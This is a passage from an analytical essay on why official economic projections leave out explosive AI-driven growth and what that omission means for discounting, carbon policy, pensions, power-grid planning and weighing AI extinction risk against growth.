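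The limits also don't favor an explosion over a slow fade. *This can go on pt 1*, a reply, accepts that 2 percent growth is unsustainable for 8,200 years but stresses how much small changes in the rate matter over such periods. At 1 percent a year, the economy would take about 16,000 years to reach the same size, and at 0.1 percent more than 160,000. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* uses similar limits to support a forecast of growth rates close to zero. Karnofsky's case for an explosion rests on the long acceleration that Roodman modeled and on the prospect of machines that can replace human minds, not on the limited number of atoms.

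The argument does show that steady growth is an assumption. Annual growth of 2 percent looks permanent on a chart that starts in 1950 but looks like a spike on one that starts in 5000 BCE. Choosing between these starting points is a judgment, and official modelers have made it without much discussion.

Modelers who look far enough ahead already drop the assumption of steady growth, but only to let growth slow. *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States* reports the U.S. part of the RFF projections, in which mean growth starts at 1.7 percent in 2021, averages about 1.5 percent from 2030 to 2100 and settles at 1 percent after 2200.

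### Comparable scenarios and missing probabilities

People who use projections want the same ones year after year. Climate researchers can compare studies because they share the SSPs, and Congress can compare bills because CBO measures them against one baseline. Dynan and colleagues also benefited from this consistency. Instead of building a budget model, they took the percentage changes that CBO had published for its faster-growth scenario and applied them to CBO's newer baseline.

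Borrowing an official scenario is convenient, but researchers who do so are likely to stay near its range. Dynan and colleagues name three further possibilities they leave unexplored: AI might have little effect, it might help lower-paid workers most, or people might take much of the gain as leisure. Growth far above their fastest scenario is not among them.

Comparability doesn't seem a good reason to leave out an explosive scenario, since one could be defined carefully and then kept fixed. Korinek and colleagues say they designed their three scenarios to make different assumptions comparable, and growth reaches 15 percent in one of them. O'Neill and colleagues converted published predictions about AI into a common set of growth paths, which required simplifying assumptions about dates but no new economics. These paths range from 0.12 percent to 30 percent growth a year, and in another,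 world output follows a fast-growth scenario until 2030 and drops to zero in 2031.

Modelers also say they cannot attach probabilities to scenarios. Dynan and colleagues call the task "exceedingly difficult", and Van Vuuren's team declined to do it for the new emissions scenarios. They have a point, since the experts who spent up to 80 hours studying each other's arguments about AI and growth still disagreed.

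Disagreement about the odds of explosive growth is a good reason to keep it out of a baseline or a formal probability distribution, but a "what if" scenario needs no probability. CBO attaches none to its faster-growth case, and the OBR attaches none to its two productivity scenarios. The RFF projections included probabilities and still capped the fastest growth, so missing probabilities can't be the main obstacle.

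### Motives that can only be inferred

The official explanations leave out some likely reasons. One is that optimistic growth assumptions make deficits look smaller. AEI's *The Congressional Budget Office’s Updated Projections* (2026) compares CBO's growth forecast of 1.8 percent with the administration's 3.0 percent. In the debt equation from the previous section, with interest rates unchanged, 3 percent growth lowers debt in 2036 from 120 to about 108 percent of GDP without any tax increases or program cuts. Assuming 10 percent growth would lower it much further.

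Politicians do make such forecasts. In May 2026, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, predicted 5 percent growth for 2027. Chinn (2026), in *Waiting for the Troika Mid-Session Review Forecast*, checked the administration's numbers in August and found that GDP so far was tracking the average of private forecasts from April. An agency that Congress relies on for impartial numbers has good reason not to publish a projection of 10 percent growth that a White House of either party could cite.

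This would explain much of CBO's caution, but CBO has not said that it guided the treatment of AI. It also applies mainly to the baseline, because a clearly labeled scenario with rising interest rates and falling wages would do little to help anyone hide a deficit.

Official forecasters may also leave out explosive growth because they want to avoid disruptive conclusions. *The Government is hyping artificial intelligence*, a commentary on the Australia Institute's news site, The Point, counts 478 mentions of AI in the Australian Treasury's report. Yet the Treasury assumes productivity growth of 1.2 percent a year, the same rate as a decade ago, with only a fraction of it due to AI. Australia's Productivity Commission had earlier estimated the gain from AI in ten years' time at $26 billion to $116 billion, or about 1 to 4 percent of a $2.7 trillion economy. The Point finds it convenient that,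 in both sets of figures, AI contributes enough to keep things roughly as they are but not enough to make life very different in 2046.

What the Treasury says about AI does not match the growth it projects, but the suggested motive is a guess. A more ordinary explanation fits equally well. The Treasury's economists may believe that AI will be as important as electricity was, and that 1.2 percent growth already includes the effect of such technologies.

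The largest unstated reason is probably that most of the people who make these projections think explosive growth is too unlikely to include. Individual economists say so openly, at least about the next 15 years. Moll and Imas, for example, expect AI to affect growth with "long and variable lags", in Milton Friedman's phrase. In the surveyed economists' combined forecast, even double-digit growth had only about a 1 percent chance in the late 2040s. Official forecasters are economists too and presumably hold similar views, but neither CBO nor the OBR has published its own probability.

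Agencies do publish scenarios they consider unlikely. Debt eventually becomes unsustainable in nearly all of the OBR's 50-year paths, and the OBR says it is not plausible for the public finances to follow such paths indefinitely. It publishes them to show how large the pressures are. CBO likewise ran a case in which debt passes 300 percent of GDP. Neither agency has yet published a similar scenario for fast growth.

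### Official exceptions

The clearest exception is a 2025 article by Wynne and Derr on the Dallas Fed's website. Its chart extends American GDP per person to 2050 under several scenarios. In one, which they call a benign singularity, machines become able to produce everything and scarcity ends, so income shoots upward. In another, machines turn against people and income falls to zero as humanity dies out.

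Wynne and Derr see "little empirical evidence" for putting much weight on either line. They prefer a path on which AI adds 0.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth for a decade, leaving income per person in 2050 only a few thousand dollars higher. That figure is the low end of a Goldman Sachs range that goes up to 3 points, with a median of 1.5. At the median, income would be about 16 percent higher instead of 3 percent. The article carries the usual notice that its views are the authors' own and not those of the Federal Reserve.

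Richey nonetheless ridicules the chart in *Even the Fed Has Caught the Singularity Bug*, complaining that neither extreme line comes from a model, a regression or even a spreadsheet, and comparing the result to fan fiction. The criticism is partly fair, because a hand-drawn curve gives no wages, interest rates or tax revenue, so planners cannot use it. But models of explosive growth already existed, and one of them could have supplied the upper line. The ridicule also suggests why a more cautious institution might not publish such a scenario.

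Other official bodies have widened their range of scenarios, though not as far as a singularity. The World Bank's *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026) includes illustrative scenarios for the 2030s and notes that estimates of AI's effect on productivity range from modest to transformative. The IMF's *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) came out of a workshop and scenario-planning exercise the fund hosted in December 2025. In June 2026, Britain's finance and science ministries announced a joint research body in a prospectus, *AI Economics Institute (AIEI)* (2026), which calls the range of plausible economic outcomes from AI "wide". A month later, the OBR published its 50-year scenarios, with the upper one 0.4 points above the baseline.

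These exercises are separate from the projections that governments use for planning and have not changed them. As of late 2026, none of the official projections in the table includes a scenario with double-digit growth, let alone explosive growth.

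## What the omission means for planning

A missing scenario matters only if it would change a decision. Suppose explosive growth has a 5 percent chance and would make output in 2100 a hundred times the baseline. Including it hardly changes the median outcome but raises the mean to almost six times the baseline (0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 5.95).

An agency that has to publish one central path can therefore ignore the boom, but a public fund that owns a share of every company has to account for it, because most of the fund's expected wealth comes from the one-in-twenty chance that the boom happens.

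Even the mean overstates how much the boom is worth, because an extra dollar matters less to richer people. The 5 percent chance is worth the same as a certain 26 percent rise in income if a dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich, but only about a 5 percent rise if it is worth a quarter as much.

### Why explosive futures count for little

Economists use the same idea to compare costs at different dates. The Ramsey rule, named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey, is the formula given earlier for interest rates:

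discount rate = impatience + η × growth

Here η (eta) measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. At η = 1, doubling someone's income halves the value of an extra dollar to them.

With impatience at 1 percent a year and η at 1, a fixed bill of $100 due in 50 years is worth $23 today if income per person grows by 2 percent a year. If income does not grow, the bill is worth $61. If income grows by 30 percent a year for one decade and 2 percent a year for the other four, the bill is worth only $2, because the people who pay it will be much richer.

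A 10 percent chance of that decade lowers the value from $23 to between $20 and $21. Even a boom that made the bill worthless would lower the value by only a tenth at that probability.

Slow growth has a larger effect. Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, showed that a planner who is unsure of the discount rate should average the discount factors (what a future dollar is worth today), not the rates. Compounding shrinks the discount factors for the higher rates to almost nothing, so the lowest rate eventually determines the result. In the table, annual growth rates of 0, 2 and 10 percent are equally likely and give discount rates of 1, 3 and 11 percent.

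| Years ahead | Single rate that gives the same value | Share of the value that comes from the zero-growth future |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.6% | 72% |
| 100 | 2.0% | 88% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 98% |

The average of the three rates is 5 percent. Discounting at that rate would value a $100 cost a century away at 76 cents today, but the correct figure is about $14.

Weitzman did consider very fast growth, imagining a "photon-based technology" that would make the growth optimists of the 1990s look timid. But such a future drops out of the average in his calculation.

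### When costs grow with the economy

Weitzman's result assumes that the payoff of a project is unrelated to how rich the world becomes. Climate damage breaks this assumption, because a larger economy has more to lose. Prest (2023), in *Disentangling the Roles of Growth Uncertainty, Discounting, and the Climate Beta*, handles this with a number β (beta), the percentage by which damage rises when income rises by 1 percent. The rate for discounting damage then becomes:

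impatience + (η − β) × growth

A fixed cost has a β of 0, which reduces the formula to the Ramsey rule. If damage is proportional to output, β is 1. If η is also 1, growth disappears from the formula, because people who are ten times as rich lose ten times as many dollars, but each dollar matters a tenth as much to them.

The next table shows how much of a cost's present value remains if growth in one decade is 30 percent a year instead of 2 percent.

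| η | Fixed cost | Cost proportional to output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 100% |
| 1.24 | 5% | 56% |
| 2 | 1% | 9% |

Prest reports an η of 1.24 and a β of about 0.9 for GIVE, a climate model that uses the RFF projections. With those values, the explosive decade would reduce the damage's present value to 44 percent of what it would otherwise be. If η were below β, the decade would raise the present value instead, and the explosive futures would matter most.

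The calculation works only if the discount rate moves with growth. In 2017, US agencies were using fixed rates of 2.5, 3 and 5 percent, and the National Academies (2017) pointed out that these had no explicit link to growth. With a fixed rate and damage proportional to output, a 10 percent chance of one explosive decade would double the estimated cost of any later damage, whereas under the Ramsey rule with η at 1, the estimate would not change. Rennert and colleagues therefore matched their discount rates to their growth projections.

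Prest also found that uncertainty about growth raises the social cost of carbon unless β equals η. In GIVE, this uncertainty adds about 10 percent to the discounted damage in 2150. That comparison holds average growth constant, but adding a chance of explosive growth also raises the average. With GIVE's values, adding that chance would therefore lower the estimated social cost of carbon, by a percentage no larger than the probability of explosive growth.

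### Carbon policy

In these formulas, warming is the same with or without a boom. But faster growth could also raise emissions, as it does in DICE-AI. The best carbon tax for 2025 in that model is $69 a tonne without AI and $36 if AI resembles an industrial revolution. The industrial-revolution case is far from explosive growth, but it gives a rough idea of what each mistake would cost.

If governments charge $36 a tonne and the boom never comes, each extra tonne emitted does $69 of damage and would have cost between $36 and $69 to avoid. If they charge $69 and the boom comes, avoiding a tonne costs up to $69 and prevents only $36 of damage. The loss is at most $33 a tonne either way, so a 10 percent chance of the boom would lower the best tax by only about $3.

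The mistakes differ more in how easily they can be corrected. A government that set its carbon tax too high can cut it. A government that set the tax too low because it expected a boom that never came can raise it, but the extra carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, and the world lacks the wealth it expected to use for adaptation.

A plan built on steady growth can also respond too slowly. If fossil fuels powered explosive growth, legislators who revise an emissions tax once a decade would raise it too late. The possibility of such growth is therefore a reason to prepare to cut emissions quickly, but it does little to justify cutting them less now.

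### Pensions and public debt

A boom would make it easy to pay the pensions of Americans who have already retired, because their benefits are tied to prices. But any rise in wages would raise benefits for new retirees.

Suppose a government expects a boom and lets its primary deficit grow from 2.1 to 5 percent of GDP. If growth stays at 1.8 percent a year, the debt equation gives debt of about 149 percent of GDP after ten years, instead of 120 percent with the smaller deficit. The government then has to raise taxes or cut spending without the extra growth it expected.

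Suppose instead that it expects steady growth and raises taxes by 2.1 percent of GDP, which closes the primary deficit. If growth turns out to be 10 percent a year, people will have paid more than they needed to, but refunding the whole decade of extra taxes would take about 14 percent of one year's GDP, less than two years of growth. Expecting a boom that doesn't come is the worse mistake here. This reasoning is weaker for benefit cuts, because many retirees who lost income would die before anyone could repay them.

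This comparison assumes that the boom raises the government's revenue. A pension agency that tested only a general rise in productivity would miss its worst case, in which output soars and wages fall.

In theory, a government that expects fast growth could have reason to borrow more today or to borrow less. Dynan and colleagues explain that a planner might want people alive now to share in the coming wealth, which means saving less. But the planner might instead want to save more, to earn the higher returns a boom could bring. The right choice depends on how much the planner values smooth consumption over time and on what households and companies do with their own savings.

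### Power grids

Electricity planners already face a version of this choice. Arshad (2026), in *A ‘mismatch in timing’*, reports that data centers' demand for power is growing by 19 percent a year, while the grid is growing by 2 percent. Power demand can grow this fast without a boom in GDP, so grid planners need a forecast for data centers more than one for economic growth.

If a region builds for 2 percent annual growth and demand grows by 10 percent a year, after ten years it can supply less than half of what customers want. If it builds for 10 percent and demand grows by only 2 percent, more than half of its capacity sits idle after the same period.

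American utilities have made the second mistake before. According to the advocacy group ARI, they based their plans in the 1970s on two decades of steady growth in demand. They overlooked slower economic growth, conservation and rising energy costs, and spent billions of dollars on capacity that their customers paid for but did not need. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact* (2026) attributes the largest public bond failure in US history, a Washington State power agency's $2.25 billion default in 1983, to a bad demand forecast. Most official growth projections also extrapolate a trend, as those planners did.

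Experts disagree about whether utilities are now more likely to build too much or too little. In November 2025, the head of the utility PPL told analysts that the near-term risk of building too much generation "simply does not exist", according to Fortune (2025). PPL said contracts backed its forecast, often with financial commitments of tens of millions of dollars. But the consultancy London Economics International (2025) found that forecasts of data center demand tend to be too high, and warned that other customers would probably pay if the demand didn't appear. A single data center campus can use as much power as a small city, as the research group RMI notes, so one canceled project can upset a utility's whole plan.

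A grid planner should weigh the cost of a shortage against the cost of idle capacity, rather than build to the median or mean forecast. If each missing unit of power costs a region three times as much as each idle unit, the region should build enough to have a 75 percent chance of meeting demand. By the same rule, a 5 percent chance of explosive demand justifies building for it only if a missing unit costs at least 19 times as much as an idle one. Shortages could be that costly if they cause blackouts, but this is much less likely if they only make a data center wait two more years for a connection.

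Regulators can also change who bears the cost. Under a "take-or-pay" contract, a data center pays for the power it reserves even if it goes unused. The consultancy E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026) counts at least 38 new sets of rates for very large customers since 2018, 30 of them from 2025 and 2026. A paper for the California State Assembly concludes that new data centers lower other customers' bills only if they cover their full long-term costs. If data centers cover those costs, the companies that know most about future demand for AI bear the risk of misjudging it.

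### Stress scenarios

An agency can keep its baseline and publish a few extreme cases beside it, as banks do when they test whether they could survive a crash. For AI, useful cases would include a boom in which wages rise, a boom in which they fall, and a collapse in AI investment. E3 (2025) similarly advises electricity planners to forecast a credible range instead of a single outcome, since overestimates leave equipment unused and underestimates lead to shortages.

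The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists recommends looking across many futures for "least regrets" solutions. One version of this method is to choose the plan whose worst possible loss is smallest. The losses below are invented to show how it works.

| Plan | Loss if growth is steady | Loss if growth is explosive | Average loss with a 5% chance of explosive growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build for steady growth | 0 | 100 | 5 |
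| Build for explosive growth | 40 | 0 | 38 |
| Build in stages | 10 | 25 | 11 |

Building in stages has the smallest worst loss, at 25. But building for steady growth has the lowest average loss unless the chance of explosive growth is above about 12 percent. Anyone who chooses the plan with the smallest worst loss is therefore acting as if explosive growth were fairly likely, even though the method doesn't explicitly use probabilities.

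### Triggers and early action

Planners can also decide in advance what evidence would change the plan. Dynan and colleagues suggest that Congress could pass laws that take effect automatically. For example, help for displaced workers might start if unemployment stayed above a set level, and the government might begin buying stock if capital's share of income passed a threshold.

A trigger based on GDP growth would have to balance speed against false alarms. Based on CBO's range for 2026, growth would exceed 5 percent by chance in about one year in 20. A three-year average would exceed it by chance less than once in 300 years, but an economy growing 30 percent a year would more than double during the three-year wait.

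Financial markets react sooner. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) cites the cross-country finding by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish that higher growth expectations go with higher long-term real interest rates. But interest rates are a weak trigger because, as described earlier, they may barely respond until investors are nearly sure of a boom. Planners can also compare their old forecasts with what happened. RMI reports that the US association of utility regulators recommends this for electricity demand, and growth forecasters could easily do the same.

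Waiting for clear evidence has its own risks. Dynan and colleagues give the example of the "China shock", the loss of American factory jobs to Chinese imports, where much of the policy debate began only after the damage had become entrenched. If AI's gains go mostly to the owners of capital, delay could be worse, because those owners might become powerful enough to block taxes or public ownership.

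They therefore suggest starting some policies now on a small scale, such as updated support for workers who lose their jobs and modest share purchases by a public investment fund. In a crisis, either would be easier to expand than to create. The support would be useful even without an AI boom, since trade and technology will keep displacing workers. The fund is a better hedge because it would gain most in the future where wages do worst. But if the government borrowed to buy the shares, it would lose money in a crash and still owe the debt.

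A cap on carbon emissions has a similar advantage over a tax that follows a fixed schedule, because the price of permits would rise in a boom without a new law. O'Neill and colleagues favor caps on resource use for a related reason, to stop people from using up the savings from greater efficiency.

### False precision and excuses for delay

The 5 percent chance at the start of this section raised mean output to six times the baseline. A 1 percent chance would raise it to only twice the baseline, and nobody can reliably tell these probabilities apart. A planner who publishes that mean as a projection is presenting a guess about one remote outcome.

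This objection is strong against using the mean, but weaker against stress scenarios or limits that hold for any kind of boom. Two people who put the chance of explosive growth at 3 percent and 10 percent can agree that this possibility should lower the present value of a fixed future cost by no more than a tenth.

Officials could still misuse the scenarios by assuming a boom to justify a lower carbon price or a larger deficit. The Cato Institute notes that the US government's carbon price rose from $7 or less under the first Trump administration to $190 under Biden, and attributes much of this kind of swing to the choice of discount rate.

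A related excuse for putting off a problem is that AI will solve it. Ye and colleagues write that AI's help with adaptation "does not necessarily justify a more lenient climate policy", because nobody knows how well it will work or which kind of AI will arrive. For costs that don't grow with the economy, the probability of a boom limits how much delay is justified. Someone who wants to halve spending on such a problem because of AI has to believe that a boom is at least 50 percent likely.

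### Growth and the risk of extinction

Some people conclude more broadly that governments should set aside problems such as climate change and pensions because AI will soon matter more than any of them. The futures with the fastest growth may also be the most dangerous. Charles Jones modeled this trade-off in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), which *American Economic Review: Insights* published in 2024.

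In Jones's simpler model, AI raises income by g percent a year but carries an annual chance δ (delta) of killing everyone. Society should keep using it until:

v = g / δ

Here v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. For the average American it is about 6, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 and a year's consumption is about $40,000. As people get richer, v rises, since they would lose more by dying and gain less from extra consumption.

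With 10 percent growth and a 1 percent annual risk, society should stop when v reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on η, which also appears in the Ramsey rule. The row for η = 1.24, GIVE's value, comes from applying Jones's formula, and the other rows are his own results.

| η | Rise in income before stopping | Years of AI-driven growth | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55-fold | 40 | 33% |
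| 1.24 | 4-fold | 14 | 13% |
| 2 | 57% | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.4 | 2% |

If the annual risk is 2 percent, g/δ is 5, which is below 6, so society should not use the AI at all. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up", so the table shows how the trade-off works but can't be used to decide whether to build such AI.

A second version assumes a one-time risk of extinction when people start using AI. With η at 2, society should accept a risk of up to 4.9 percent in exchange for 10 percent growth. Even infinite income would raise the limit only to 7.1 percent, because the benefit of extra income has a ceiling when η is above 1. If AI also halved the death rate, the limit would rise to 29 percent, because the benefit of longer lives has no such ceiling. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) likewise finds that the decision depends on η. In one set of its results, society should build transformative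 AI in most cases when η is 0.7 and never when it is 2.

This weakens the case for neglecting other problems in favor of AI. If η is 2, a planner valuing a pension promise gives explosive futures little weight, but growth is also a poor reason to risk extinction. Growth justifies rushing toward AI only if η is close to 1, and at that value climate damage keeps most or all of its present value in a boom.

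The danger of AI is a better reason to give it priority than the growth it might bring. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, estimates that avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each American, which is more than a year of GDP per person. In most of the cases he modeled, this justifies spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year on reducing the risk, even if the welfare of future generations is given no weight. The result supports spending more on AI safety, but it doesn't show that the money should come from climate policy or pensions.

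Extinction would make other long-term plans pointless, so a high risk of it lowers their value. An annual risk of 1 percent would reduce the expected value of anything 50 years away by about 40 percent. Reducing the risk would therefore make those plans more valuable.

Other links between the problems are less certain. O'Neill and colleagues argue that an economy devoted to growth makes both environmental damage and AI more dangerous, partly because misinformation from AI weakens the institutions that oversee its safety. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) describes an opposing view, that faster technological progress can reduce the danger by bringing safety sooner. Climate policy and AI support each other in DICE-AI, which leaves out extinction. Ye and colleagues find that if AI resembles an industrial revolution, the best share of output to invest in it in 2100 is 5.1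 percent under weak climate policy and 12.7 percent when governments hold warming to 2°C, because machines are more productive in a cooler world.
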